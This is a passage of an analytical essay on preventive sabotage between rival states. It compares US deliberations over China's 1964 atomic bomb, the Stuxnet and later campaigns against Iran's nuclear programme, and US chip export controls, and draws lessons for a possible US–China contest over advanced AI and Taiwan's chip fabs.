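But the defender would also hassle when there was no war to prevent. For example, if it could not hassle, it would accept a rise of 0.15 peacefully. With F at 0.2, accepting gives it 0.45, while hassling gives it 0.48 after allowing for the 10 per cent risk of war. So it hassles, and creates that risk where there was none. The substitution claim and the added-trigger objection can therefore both be right, for rises of different sizes. China could find sabotage attractive even if American AI progress were too slow for it to consider war.

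Finally, only the defender can hassle in Schram's model. The rising state can accept the outcome or go to war, but it cannot retaliate with its own sabotage, as either side could under MAIM. In the first example, without accidental escalation, hassling was worth only 0.05 more than war to China, the defender. If American retaliation lowered China's payoff by more than that, China would do better to go to war. Retaliation on the same scale would also deter China from sabotaging the smaller rise, where hassling without the risk of accidents also gains it 0.05. Reliable American retaliation would therefore deter both the sabotage that adds a risk of war and the sabotage that substitutes for war.

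## American plans against China's atomic programme, 1963–64

The United States, China and Taiwan were in a similar position sixty years ago, with the roles reversed. China was the rising state, and the United States had to decide whether to interfere before China tested its first atomic bomb. Officials in Washington considered bombing the Chinese plants or air-dropping saboteurs from Taiwan, as *Superintelligence Strategy* also mentions. They did neither, and China tested a bomb on 16 October 1964. Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstructed the debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*.

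### Kennedy's interest in a strike

Mao Zedong authorised the bomb programme in January 1955, during a crisis over islands in the Taiwan Strait. In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, told the director of the CIA that Kennedy considered a nuclear China "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act. William Foster, Kennedy's arms control director, later recalled that Kennedy had wondered aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy China's nuclear plants.

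In April 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to force China to accept a ban on nuclear tests. The list began with diplomacy and propaganda and went on to sabotage or invasion by Taiwan's forces, a naval blockade, conventional air attacks and a single tactical nuclear weapon. This is much the same range as the escalation ladder in the MAIM proposal. But the acting chairman, General Curtis LeMay, called overt force "unrealistic". China might retaliate, and even if it signed a treaty, it might not keep to it.

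The chiefs thought Soviet cooperation could make the difference between escalation and a quick Chinese surrender. The Soviet Union was still formally China's ally, but the two governments were quarrelling bitterly. At a White House meeting in June 1963, Foster said the United States and the Soviet Union together could deal with China, even if that took "an accidental drop on their facilities". Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, takes this to mean a bombing and finds it hard to see how anyone could have staged such an accident deep inside China.

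The Soviet Union was not interested. Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May 1963, but Dobrynin complained about American plans to share control of nuclear missiles with West Germany and refused to discuss China. In July, Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to ask whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev replied that a bomb would make China "more restrained", because countries without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest. Burr and Richelson think Khrushchev could hardly have discussed an attack on another communist state without damaging his position.

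### Taiwan's offer

Chiang Ching-kuo was the head of Taiwan's security services and the son of its president, Chiang Kai-shek, whose government had lost the mainland to the Communists in 1949 and still hoped to recover it. According to the State Department's *Draft Minutes* (1963), Chiang Ching-kuo told Bundy in Washington on 10 September 1963 that Taiwan wanted to send raiders by sea and air, starting with small teams and moving to large ones in three stages six months apart. He also wanted to remove China's missile sites and atomic installations. He said Taiwan would accept full political responsibility and needed only transport and technical help from the United States.

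Bundy replied that Washington gave high priority to weakening the Chinese government, and particularly its nuclear programme, but did not want to start a major conflict. A large attack with the United States in a leading role might also push China and the Soviet Union back together. Because Taiwan's recent small raids had achieved little, he doubted that bigger ones would do better.

Kennedy met Chiang the next day and asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, a nuclear site in northern China, without being shot down. Chiang said that CIA officials had called the operation feasible. Kennedy wanted better intelligence first, to avoid another failure like the CIA-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The two governments agreed to set up a joint group to plan raids on nuclear sites, and any operation would need top-level approval from both. The CIA's *Notes for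 Mr. McCone* (1963) record that Chiang went home understanding that the United States would not support a sudden military attempt to retake the mainland.

The United States was interested in a raid as a way to delay China's bomb, while Chiang saw attacks on nuclear sites as part of a campaign to weaken and eventually overthrow the Communist government. If Taiwanese commandos had landed at Baotou, Chinese leaders would have had good reason to fear an invasion.

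### The options in the 1964 study

Planning continued after Kennedy's death in November 1963. In April 1964, the State Department planner Robert Johnson examined the possible attacks in detail in *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*. Johnson (1964) drew on comments from the CIA and the Pentagon and believed his paper reflected a broad consensus among the agencies. The table sets out the four methods of attack.

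| Method | Expected result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| American air attack | Known plants out of action for a few years | Lasting damage would take a heavy attack, at high political cost |
| Air attack by Taiwan | Very little without American help | Taiwan had no significant bomber force, so American involvement would be obvious |
| Ground attack by agents inside China | None | The United States had no suitable agents there |
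| Sabotage team dropped from Taiwan | Key parts of a plant disabled | China might retaliate against Taiwan |

Even a successful attack would have stopped production for only four or five years. The United States would then have had to decide whether to attack again, probably against better defences. A longer delay would have required destroying China's research laboratories and killing its scientists and engineers. Robert Johnson thought this would be even harder to justify, and aerial photographs could not identify the laboratories.

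He considered the sabotage team the most politically feasible of the four methods. A hundred men might overwhelm the guards at one plant and wreck something important before the Chinese killed them. But China would tighten security everywhere after the first raid, so teams would probably have to hit several plants at once. China might also keep quiet about the damage and make superficial repairs, so that American analysts could not tell from photographs whether a reactor still worked. If China sabotaged an AI project, it could likewise be unsure how much damage it had done, and might stay afraid and try something more destructive.

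The study also considered threats, such as letting China discover that Taiwanese pilots were training to bomb its nuclear plants. This is close to a MAIM threat. Robert Johnson was wary of open warnings because he expected China to respond by strengthening its air defences and citing American hostility as proof that it needed a bomb. When a senior official suggested in September 1964 that the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, might hint at preventive action in a speech, Robert Johnson objected on similar grounds.

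### The wrong target

An atomic bomb needs either plutonium, which comes from a reactor, or highly enriched uranium. American analysts assumed that China would use plutonium and mistook a plant at Baotou, which handled an earlier stage of uranium processing, for a plutonium reactor. The enriched uranium for the first bomb came from a plant at Lanzhou, which produced its first satisfactory batch in January 1964. Three months later, Robert Johnson's study still described Lanzhou as incomplete. Taiwan's intelligence services had believed that Lanzhou was active in 1963, but nobody in Washington seems to have taken this seriously.

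The raid Kennedy and Chiang discussed would therefore have missed the plant that made the explosive material. It might have interrupted the supply of processed uranium, but the Americans would have believed they had done much more.

The CIA also got the date wrong. In late August 1964, after satellite photographs had revealed a test site, it concluded that China would probably not test a bomb before the end of the year, but the test came seven weeks later. The United States watched a few large industrial plants with spy planes and satellites, and it still misjudged both what the plants made and how soon a bomb would be ready. A Chinese government trying to judge how close an American company was to an intelligence recursion would have less to photograph.

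### Sabotage as a replacement for bombing

American officials turned to sabotage partly because it seemed an easier substitute for bombing. Burr notes that in early November 1963 Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was dissatisfied with a plan for air attacks. Two weeks later Taylor sent his colleagues a paper on unconventional warfare against China's programme. The chiefs finished a plan for a conventional air attack in December, but it needed so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same plants.

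Sabotage was not a replacement for a full-scale war, because senior officials did not intend to fight one if sabotage proved impossible. They were choosing between a limited attack and letting China have the bomb. In terms of Schram's model, China's expected rise was too small to make the United States go to war, so hassling could delay the bomb, but there was no full-scale war for it to prevent. Kennedy might have been an exception, since Burr and Richelson say that nobody can know whether he would eventually have ordered military action. If he had been about to bomb the plants, sabotage might have replaced the bombing.

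Robert Johnson also thought sabotage could lead to fighting in the Taiwan Strait. He considered Chinese retaliation against Taiwan less likely after a secret raid than after a bombing, but still possible. If China retaliated, the United States would have had to strike back, which could widen the conflict, or leave an ally to absorb the damage. Partly for this reason, he preferred to reserve covert action until China had already attacked someone. His study therefore supports the claim that sabotage could substitute for bombing at less risk of war, but also the objection that sabotage adds a trigger for war when the alternative is restraint.

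### Why Washington held back

The main argument for restraint was that the bomb would change less than Kennedy feared. In a separate study in October 1963, Robert Johnson had concluded that it would not alter the military balance in Asia. Chinese leaders would still have strong reason to be cautious, because the United States could devastate China and China could not reach the United States. He expected the bomb to win China prestige and make its neighbours more accommodating, but he thought Washington could counter this by reassuring its allies. The 1964 study therefore found that the bomb did not justify "great political costs or high military risks".

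Some officials disagreed with this reasoning. Bundy complained that a summary of it "defused the issue too much". George Rathjens, an arms control official, later argued that Robert Johnson had underestimated the effects of a Chinese bomb and given too little weight to the possibility that an attack would discourage other countries from building their own. A Pentagon office warned in October 1964 that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might mean considering the possibility of 100 million American deaths.

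On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' view that it would be better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They still wanted to ask Moscow once more about joint action. When Bundy did so ten days later, Dobrynin implied that he already took a Chinese bomb for granted. Burr and Richelson think the president's wish to avoid a war with China mattered most. He was also running for re-election as the peace candidate, but they are less sure how much that mattered.

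The decision allowed the United States to attack the nuclear plants only if it was already fighting China. Two months later Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told the Joint Chiefs that China's nuclear programme was a greater long-term threat than North Vietnam, and worth targeting if heavy bombing of North Vietnam began. President Johnson did not let the Vietnam War spread in this way. But McNamara's suggestion shows how officials who reject a preventive attack in peacetime may reconsider it during a war that began for other reasons. Delaney expects much the same of attacks on data centres during a war over Taiwan.

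### The cost of accepting the bomb

China's nuclear test shocked Taiwan's government more than any other in the region. Chiang Kai-shek challenged the United States to give him the means to destroy China's nuclear plants, according to Burr and Richelson's *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001). Washington offered assurances instead. At a later meeting in Bundy's office, described in Cooper's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the Americans told Chiang Ching-kuo that they still wanted to avoid enlarging the war in Vietnam or starting a full-scale conflict on the mainland.

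In the years that followed, the United States restricted exports that might help China's nuclear programme, spent heavily on monitoring it, and used the prospect of Chinese missiles to justify missile defences. China did not become more aggressive towards its neighbours in the way Kennedy had feared. Some forecasts of China's progress were far too early. In 1965 American naval intelligence expected China to have submarine-launched missiles within a few years, and navy officials proposed sinking the first such submarine on its maiden voyage. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s. Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack in 1964 would have done far more harm than good.

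Their account barely goes beyond 1969, and some harmful consequences came later. India, whose reaction had worried American officials from the start, tested a nuclear device in 1974. China eventually built missiles that could reach American cities, which makes it more dangerous for the United States to defend Taiwan today. Robert Johnson had considered this possibility but thought China's fear of destruction would keep such a force from being a credible threat. Still, these consequences do not show that an attack would have been wiser. Johnson estimated that it would have delayed the programme by at most five years, and China would probably have rebuilt its plants underground.

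### How far the comparison holds

The United States did not attack, even though China could not retaliate with nuclear weapons and would have struggled to take Taiwan. *Study of A Communist Chinese Nuclear Capability*, a RAND report for the US Air Force, found that a conventional campaign against the island would bring extremely heavy losses and have only a remote chance of success. Today both countries have nuclear weapons, and China's conventional forces are far stronger. If officials in 1964 worried about retaliation against Taiwan, officials now should worry more.

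But American officials could also wait without great risk, because the United States would still be far ahead after China's first bomb. Robert Johnson's case for restraint depended on that lead. His argument would do little to reassure a government that expected its weapons to become useless once a rival had superintelligence. Sabotage in 1964 would also have meant sending a hundred men to near-certain death, whereas hackers can now attack a data centre from their own country. Governments may therefore be more willing to use sabotage, and to use it more than once.

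Taiwan's position has changed the most. In 1963 it offered pilots, commandos and a place to launch them from, and China's reason to attack the island would have been to punish a raid or prevent the next one. Destroying its airfields would not have weakened the American nuclear arsenal. Today China could slow American AI by destroying Taiwan's chip factories, so it could have a reason to attack even if nobody on the island had taken part in any sabotage.

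## Iran's nuclear programme from Stuxnet to air strikes

Iran's nuclear programme shows more about what happens after sabotage than China's does, because the United States never sabotaged China's programme before its first atomic test in 1964. Over two decades, the United States and Israel used sabotage, sanctions, diplomacy and bombing to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon, which Iran denies wanting. Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to the American part of this campaign in September 2025, three months after American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites and five months before a much larger war began.

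### Stuxnet at Natanz

Natural uranium contains too little of the isotope that a bomb needs. Iran raised the proportion by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, tall cylinders that turn at supersonic speed. Its main plant for this was underground at Natanz. In 2006 President George W. Bush had few good options for stopping the programme. His vice-president, Dick Cheney, wanted him to consider air strikes. Officials reviewed the military options several times and concluded that an attack would inflame the region with uncertain results. The CIA had already slipped faulty parts into Iran's supply chain, with little effect.

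The administration then tried a cyberattack, code-named Olympic Games. Sanger (2012), in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, reconstructed the operation from interviews with unnamed officials. The control computers at Natanz had no internet connection, so spies and unwitting maintenance workers carried the code inside, some of it on thumb drives. It took months for a first program to map the controls and send the map back to the US National Security Agency. The agency and an Israeli military unit then wrote a worm, which outsiders later named Stuxnet, and tested it on replicas of Iran's centrifuges.

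Stuxnet recorded normal readings for weeks, then changed the centrifuges' speed and played the old readings back to the control room. Albright, Brannan and Walrond of the Institute for Science and International Security described one attack sequence in a report, reprinted in part in a law-school exercise, *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015). The worm pushed the centrifuges from their usual 1,064 hertz towards 1,410 for 15 minutes, waited 27 days, and then slowed them towards 2 hertz for 50 minutes. The changes probably caused vibrations that broke the machines.

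The first attacks came in 2008. Intercepts showed that the Iranians did not know what was causing the failures, and one official told Sanger that Iran fired people because of them. In the summer of 2010 a programming error let the worm escape onto the internet, where security researchers found it, but President Obama decided to continue the attacks.

The attackers wanted the failures to look like accidents, so the early attacks could not deter Iran from enriching uranium. Stuxnet is therefore much weaker evidence about the threats MAIM relies on than about sabotage that a state carries out.

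### How much time it gained

Accounts differ on when the damage occurred. According to Sanger, an attack a few weeks after the worm's discovery temporarily disabled nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then running. But *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, before the discovery. Israel National News, citing the Washington Post, gives the same earlier period and puts the loss at about 10 per cent of 9,000 centrifuges. There may have been two waves of damage, or Sanger's sources may have confused the dates. Albright and his colleagues also note that this type of centrifuge often broke without sabotage, though not usually in such numbers.

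The Obama administration's internal estimates put the delay from Stuxnet at 18 months to two years. *Diplomacy and Sanctions, Yes*, on the Belfer Center's website, puts it at only a year or so.

The loss of centrifuges cannot by itself explain the official estimate. If a fifth of the machines stood idle for a year, Iran would lose a fifth of a year's output, or about two and a half months. At that rate, losing 18 months of output would take more than seven years. The estimate must therefore rest mostly on other effects, such as expansion that Iran postponed. Some other effects did occur. When a few centrifuges failed, operators shut down whole groups of 164 to look for the cause, and they removed machines that had been working well.

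Iran's output nevertheless recovered quickly. Its engineers replaced the broken parts even though sanctions barred them from buying nuclear equipment abroad. An analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. It quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who thought Stuxnet had produced "only a temporary slow-down" at best. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka 2013) calls the evidence of any impact circumstantial and argues that the worm may even have benefited Iran. That could be true if the attack taught Iranian engineers to protect their systems while doing little lasting harm.

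### Keeping Israel from bombing

The United States brought Israel into the operation because Israel had skilled hackers and good intelligence about Natanz. American officials also wanted to dissuade the Israelis from bombing Iran themselves, and several told Sanger that Israel would believe the sabotage was working only if it took part in every aspect of it. Obama told aides that if Olympic Games failed, there would be no time for sanctions and diplomacy. Israel might then attack, and the fighting could spread across the region.

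American officials ran a sabotage campaign partly because they expected it to prevent a war, which is the substitution claim in practice. However, Sanger does not report that any Israeli leader dropped a plan to attack because of it. The United States had already decided against bombing, so for Washington, as in 1964, sabotage was an alternative to doing nothing. It might have replaced an attack only in Israel's case.

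Israel came close to attacking Iran, or appeared to, after Stuxnet had done most of its damage. In November 2011 its defence minister, Ehud Barak, began to warn that within about nine months Iran would enter a "zone of immunity", in which its nuclear programme could withstand an Israeli strike. Iran had been building a second enrichment plant, which Obama had revealed in September 2009, at Fordow, near Qom. Israel lacked the bombs that allowed the United States to reach fortified sites, so it had less time to act.

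In *Restraining an Ally* (2018), the political scientist Daniel Sobelman argues that Barak and the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, created a war scare to press Washington for a binding promise to use force if necessary. The threat was partly real. Barak recalled that in the summer of 2012 a confidant of Netanyahu asked him about attacking Iran two weeks before the American election, when Obama would feel compelled to support Israel or at least keep quiet. The American ambassador believed that Israel could strike with no more than an hour or two's notice.

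Attacks on Iran's programme continued during the scare. A paper from Brandeis University lists an explosion at a missile-testing site in November 2011 that killed senior officers, another that month in Isfahan, where Iran had a uranium conversion plant, and the killing of a Natanz scientist in January 2012. Many people assumed that Israel's intelligence service, Mossad, was behind the assassinations of Iranian scientists, which the US secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, publicly denounced. Talk of war continued despite the attacks, and press coverage of a possible Israeli strike had grown so heavy since August 2012 that the Congressional Research Service's briefing for Congress on the subject, *Israel* (2012), needed an update in September.

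### The 2015 agreement and its collapse

Neither country attacked. The United States pressed Israel to hold back while it tightened sanctions on Iran, including measures against oil sales and the central bank. Sobelman thinks Israeli pressure was partly responsible for those measures. In March 2013 American and Iranian officials opened a direct secret channel in Oman. An interim agreement that November froze parts of the nuclear programme, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment and wider inspections in return for sanctions relief.

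President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, although Iran was complying with it, and reimposed sanctions. In Fearon's model, the rising state cannot be trusted to keep a bargain, but here the stronger state abandoned the agreement. That may make other governments less willing to give up a dangerous programme in return for American promises.

Iran expanded enrichment after the withdrawal, and sabotage resumed. In April 2021 a blackout hit Natanz. *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* reports Albright's view that the saboteurs wanted to destroy centrifuges, which can break if they lose power suddenly. Within days Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, much closer than before to the 90 per cent typical of weapons, and its president described this as a response to the attack. The sabotage may have destroyed some centrifuges, but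 it also gave Iran an occasion to move closer to a bomb.

### The strikes of June 2025 and what followed

On 12 June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations nuclear inspectorate, found Iran in breach of its obligations. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel started bombing that day. The United States also struck Iran, hitting Fordow, which Israel's weapons could not reach. Iran fired missiles at Israel, and a ceasefire ended the fighting after twelve days.

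Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes Iran's enrichment plants, other than one at Isfahan, as destroyed or badly damaged. The air strikes did far more damage than Stuxnet had. But Iran has since kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. A year after the strikes, the IAEA had no information on the stockpile of enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). By November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

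The bombing therefore reduced Iran's nuclear capability but also left outsiders knowing less about it, much as Robert Johnson had feared a raid on China would.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, with hundreds of air strikes that killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Days earlier Trump had said that Iran had restarted its nuclear programme, which he had previously called "obliterated". He and his officials gave other reasons for the war, including Iran's missiles, its killing of protesters and the hope of a new government, so the nuclear programme was at most part of the cause. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and the Gulf states and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's traded oil passes.

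In June the two sides signed a memorandum to end the war. Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions but not permanently end them, according to the Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The ceasefire collapsed in July. In November Iran ruled out sending its uranium abroad (International Business Times, *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country*, 2026). It also raised the prospect of enriching to 90 per cent, according to Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*. By then Trump was suggesting that diplomacy could avert another major round of fighting (Salem, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, 2026).

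### Bought time or mere delay

Schram's work supports a favourable reading of this history, in which sabotage helped prevent an attack during the most dangerous years of the dispute. He counts Stuxnet as hassling, which he compares to a steam valve. Nobody bombed Iran's enrichment plants between the first cyberattacks in 2008 and June 2025, and in that time diplomats reached an agreement that limited the programme. Even a year's delay could have been decisive if it postponed a crisis until the tougher sanctions were in place. The agreement later failed because an American president left it, not because of the sabotage.

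Barzashka and Lindsay give reasons for the less favourable view that sabotage delayed enrichment a little and settled nothing. They wrote before the agreement, and later events strengthen that view. Iran ended up with more centrifuges, purer uranium and better-protected sites, and it still suffered two bombing campaigns. The limited strikes of 2025 did not bring lasting peace either, since a much larger war followed within nine months.

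Sabotage cannot fully explain Iran's decision to build underground, because work on Fordow had begun before September 2009 and Stuxnet did not become public until the summer of 2010. Fear of air strikes is a likelier motive. Moving underground did not prevent an attack, but it meant that the eventual attack needed American bombers, which helped draw a second country into the war.

People who hold either view could agree that Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme by one or two years, but still disagree about whether Israel would have bombed Iran around 2010 without the sabotage. If it would have, Stuxnet may have prevented a war, and even a short delay was very valuable. If not, Stuxnet slowed some centrifuges at a time when no one was going to attack Iran anyway.

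Israel had already bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, so an attack on Iran was plausible, and American officials took the danger seriously. In recordings that Israeli television broadcast in 2015, Barak said that he and Netanyahu had wanted to strike in 2010, but the head of the armed forces told them the military was not ready. If so, Israeli leaders were willing to attack despite the sabotage, and something else stopped them.

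Israel also depended heavily on the United States. The Diplomat's *Why Israel Won't Go It Alone* (2011) argued that an attack without American consent would risk $3 billion in aid and the support of pro-Israel groups in Washington. Sobelman cites research finding that strong allies usually succeed when they use their resources to restrain weaker ones. On this evidence, American influence would probably have held Israel back even without Stuxnet, though perhaps with more difficulty.

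Barak's deadline is another reason for doubt. He feared that Iran's programme would become impossible for Israel to destroy, and Stuxnet broke centrifuges at Natanz but did nothing to slow construction at Fordow. It may have eased Israeli fears about how soon Iran could have a bomb, but it did not ease the fear of losing the chance to strike, which is the core of the preventive motive as Levy describes it.

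The available evidence therefore supports a modest version of the favourable reading. Sabotage probably made it easier for Washington to ask Israel to wait in 2009 and 2010. By 2012, sanctions and direct American pressure seem to have mattered more. Israeli cabinet records could change this judgement if they showed that ministers postponed a planned strike because of the losses at Natanz.

### Why China is a harder case

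Iran had no nuclear weapons and few ways to hurt the United States at home. It set up a military cyber unit after Stuxnet, but in 2012 Sanger found little evidence that Iran had begun to strike back. American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians with attacks on American banks between 2011 and 2013. The attacks, which may have been revenge for Stuxnet, sanctions or both, disrupted websites and did not lead to war.

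China could retaliate against American sabotage of its AI projects far more forcefully than Iran could against sabotage of its nuclear programme. Chinese hackers could attack American data centres, and Obama had worried about this kind of vulnerability because no country depended more on computer systems than the United States. China's nuclear weapons would also make it far riskier for Washington to follow failed sabotage with bombing, as it did in Iran. That risk might keep a dispute over AI from becoming a war, but it would also leave the United States with fewer options if sabotage failed.

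China could also respond to sabotage by acting against Taiwan. In 2026 Iran could not match American air power, so it blocked the Strait of Hormuz, a shipping route on which the world economy depended. China could similarly target Taiwan's chip exports. Iran blocked the strait only in a war that threatened its government, and had left it open after Stuxnet and during the strikes of June 2025. Chinese leaders might likewise answer limited sabotage with a limited response. But they want Taiwan for its own sake, so a lesser provocation could lead them to blockade it if they were already considering doing so.

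The comparison with Stuxnet changes if China sabotages American AI. The United States used Stuxnet to reassure Israel, which relied on it for money and weapons. China has no protector that could ask it to wait before moving against Taiwan, so its leaders would have to decide for themselves whether the sabotage was enough. Experts still disagree about how much Stuxnet achieved, even though inspectors' cameras at Natanz recorded workers removing centrifuges. Chinese officials would have no such footage from American data centres to help them judge their own sabotage.

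Saboteurs might also have too little time. Olympic Games took about two years to go from proposal to first attacks, on a single plant whose centrifuges the attackers could copy. An intelligence recursion might be over in less time, so China would need malware in place before the recursion began. Schram points out that a target can repair a flaw once it detects an attack, which gives a state reason to save its best tools for when they matter most. If China saved them for a recursion, it could not use them to reassure itself in the meantime.

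Even after a successful attack, China would still need to make use of the time it gained. Stuxnet was exposed five years before the 2015 nuclear agreement, but the longest official estimate of the delay it caused was no more than two years. Sanctions on Iran and American pressure on Israel not to attack were needed for the remaining time. China has no comparable economic hold over the United States, except perhaps its control of some raw materials, so it would have less to bargain with when American developers recovered.

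## Chip export controls as a way of slowing a rival

The United States has an economic hold over China's AI industry because American companies design the best AI chips. Since October 2022, it has used that hold by restricting which chips Chinese companies can buy. Export controls differ from sabotage in that they are public and break nothing, but both are meant to limit a rival's AI by means short of war. Export controls also act slowly, as the loss of Taiwan's fabs would.

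### The rules since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and machines for making them, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a follow-up rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Exporters needed a licence, which officials would normally refuse. Since November 2023 the licence requirement has also covered companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent, wherever they operate, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

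The United States then tightened its controls and later loosened them. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Trump administration declined to enforce. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, in January 2026 officials began judging licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming they would refuse them. Among other conditions, exporters had to certify that American customers had enough supply.

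Chinese companies could still rent powerful chips over the internet from data centres in other countries. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 targets this practice (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 chips, and linked data centres count together. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence or risk losing future supplies. Because Washington suspects that chips reach China through Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to those countries, though many American-owned buyers are exempt.

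This growth has a precedent in CoCom, through which Western countries restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) argues that CoCom kept expanding, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and that the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway. The paper describes the current controls on China as similarly porous.

### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

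Chinese developers say the shortage of advanced chips hurts them. DeepSeek's chief executive has called it the company's most significant challenge, according to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick. A company that wants subsidies or looser American rules has reason to complain, but DeepSeek also had to delay a model, which is stronger evidence that the shortage hurts it.

The gap between Chinese and American models has nevertheless stayed small. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick estimated the gap at a few months in August 2025, close to Epoch AI's rough figure for 2026. Chinese developers therefore do not seem to be dropping out of the competition.

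Chinese AI companies have learned to do more with fewer chips. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on far fewer chips than its competitors used for comparable models. In Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson suggests that the export controls may have caused this, since companies that can buy more chips have less need to economise.

Model scores can also hide a chip shortage, because a developer with few chips can use most of them to train one good model and have little compute left for research or customers. The shortage would matter much more in an intelligence recursion, when research would need a great deal of compute. Controls that set China back a few months today could leave it far behind then, and Chinese leaders can foresee this as easily as American leaders can.

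American developers are short of chips too. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2026 that his company's output was the bottleneck for AI, and that heavy new investment would not raise capacity significantly until 2028 or 2029 (quoted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*). While supply is that tight, chips that China cannot buy go to other buyers, often American companies.

### Slowing a rise to make war unnecessary

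The theoretical case for controls comes from *Sanctions and Preventive War* (McCormack and Pascoe, 2017), which models a state that expects a rival to gain on it militarily and can impose sanctions. The sanctions hurt both economies but shift military power back towards the state that imposes them. They can remove the reason for a preventive war by smoothing the change in power. The logic is close to Schram's, with trade restrictions in place of limited force.

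McCormack and Pascoe also argue for judging sanctions against what would have happened without them. Sanctions can succeed even if the state imposing them ends up weaker than it began, as long as it would otherwise have declined further or gone to war. On this view, China's progress since 2022 does not prove that chip controls failed. But success is just as hard to prove, because nobody can observe the AI that China would have built with as many Nvidia chips as it wanted.

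In the model, as Peace Science Digest's *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace* summarises it, weak sanctions leave the shift in power intact, while very harsh ones can drive the target to arm faster or to attack before they take effect. American sanctions on Iran during its war with Iraq in the 1980s fell between these extremes. Iran relied on Western parts, and by the end of the war only 12 of its 500 helicopters still worked. It did not attack to escape the sanctions, but it was already fighting a long war and had little strength to spare for another, so the case is weak evidence of how a target as strong as China would react.

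By this argument, an American president who trusts chip export controls to keep Chinese AI behind has less reason to consider bombing Chinese data centres. That is a real benefit if China would otherwise overtake the United States. But the United States has been ahead so far, so the controls have reduced an incentive to attack that was already weak.

### China's stake in Taiwan's fabs

US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, two months before the first controls. China responded with large military exercises and missile launches, but its trade sanctions mainly targeted Taiwanese farm products and spared chips. Copeland (2022), in *When Trade Leads to War*, attributes this to China's dependence on Taiwan for more than 90 per cent of its high-tech chips. The Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* also treats that dependence as a limit on Chinese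 retaliation.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that the controls weakened this restraint. Thompson had made the same point in Stratechery's *Chips and China*, three weeks after the controls began, and he went further in *TSMC Risk*. He argued that if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to eliminate TSMC, which it could do with missiles, without invading. Taiwan also leads in the older, simpler chips that go into cars and appliances. The United States has few factories for these chips and China is building many, so the loss of TSMC would hurt American industry well beyond AI.

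A halt in Taiwanese production would still hurt China badly. China gets about a third of its semiconductors from the island, according to Asia Times, and the controls don't cover ordinary chips. Some analysts also doubt that chips ever protected Taiwan much. If they are right, the controls have removed little protection. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China’s Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent War* argues that this dependence makes using force more damaging for Beijing, but that the goal of unification outweighs it. The experts in Domino Theory's *Is the Silicon Shield Real* generally agree that it is outdated to think China would spare Taiwan for its chips.

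Salter (2022) argues in *Trade less, raid less* that cutting economic ties with China lowers the risk of war, because countries have always fought to protect their commercial interests. To lower the risk of war over Taiwan this way, both powers would have to stop needing the island's chips. Chip controls have reduced only China's need. American AI companies depend on TSMC as much as before, so a strike on its fabs would now harm China less without reducing the harm to the United States.

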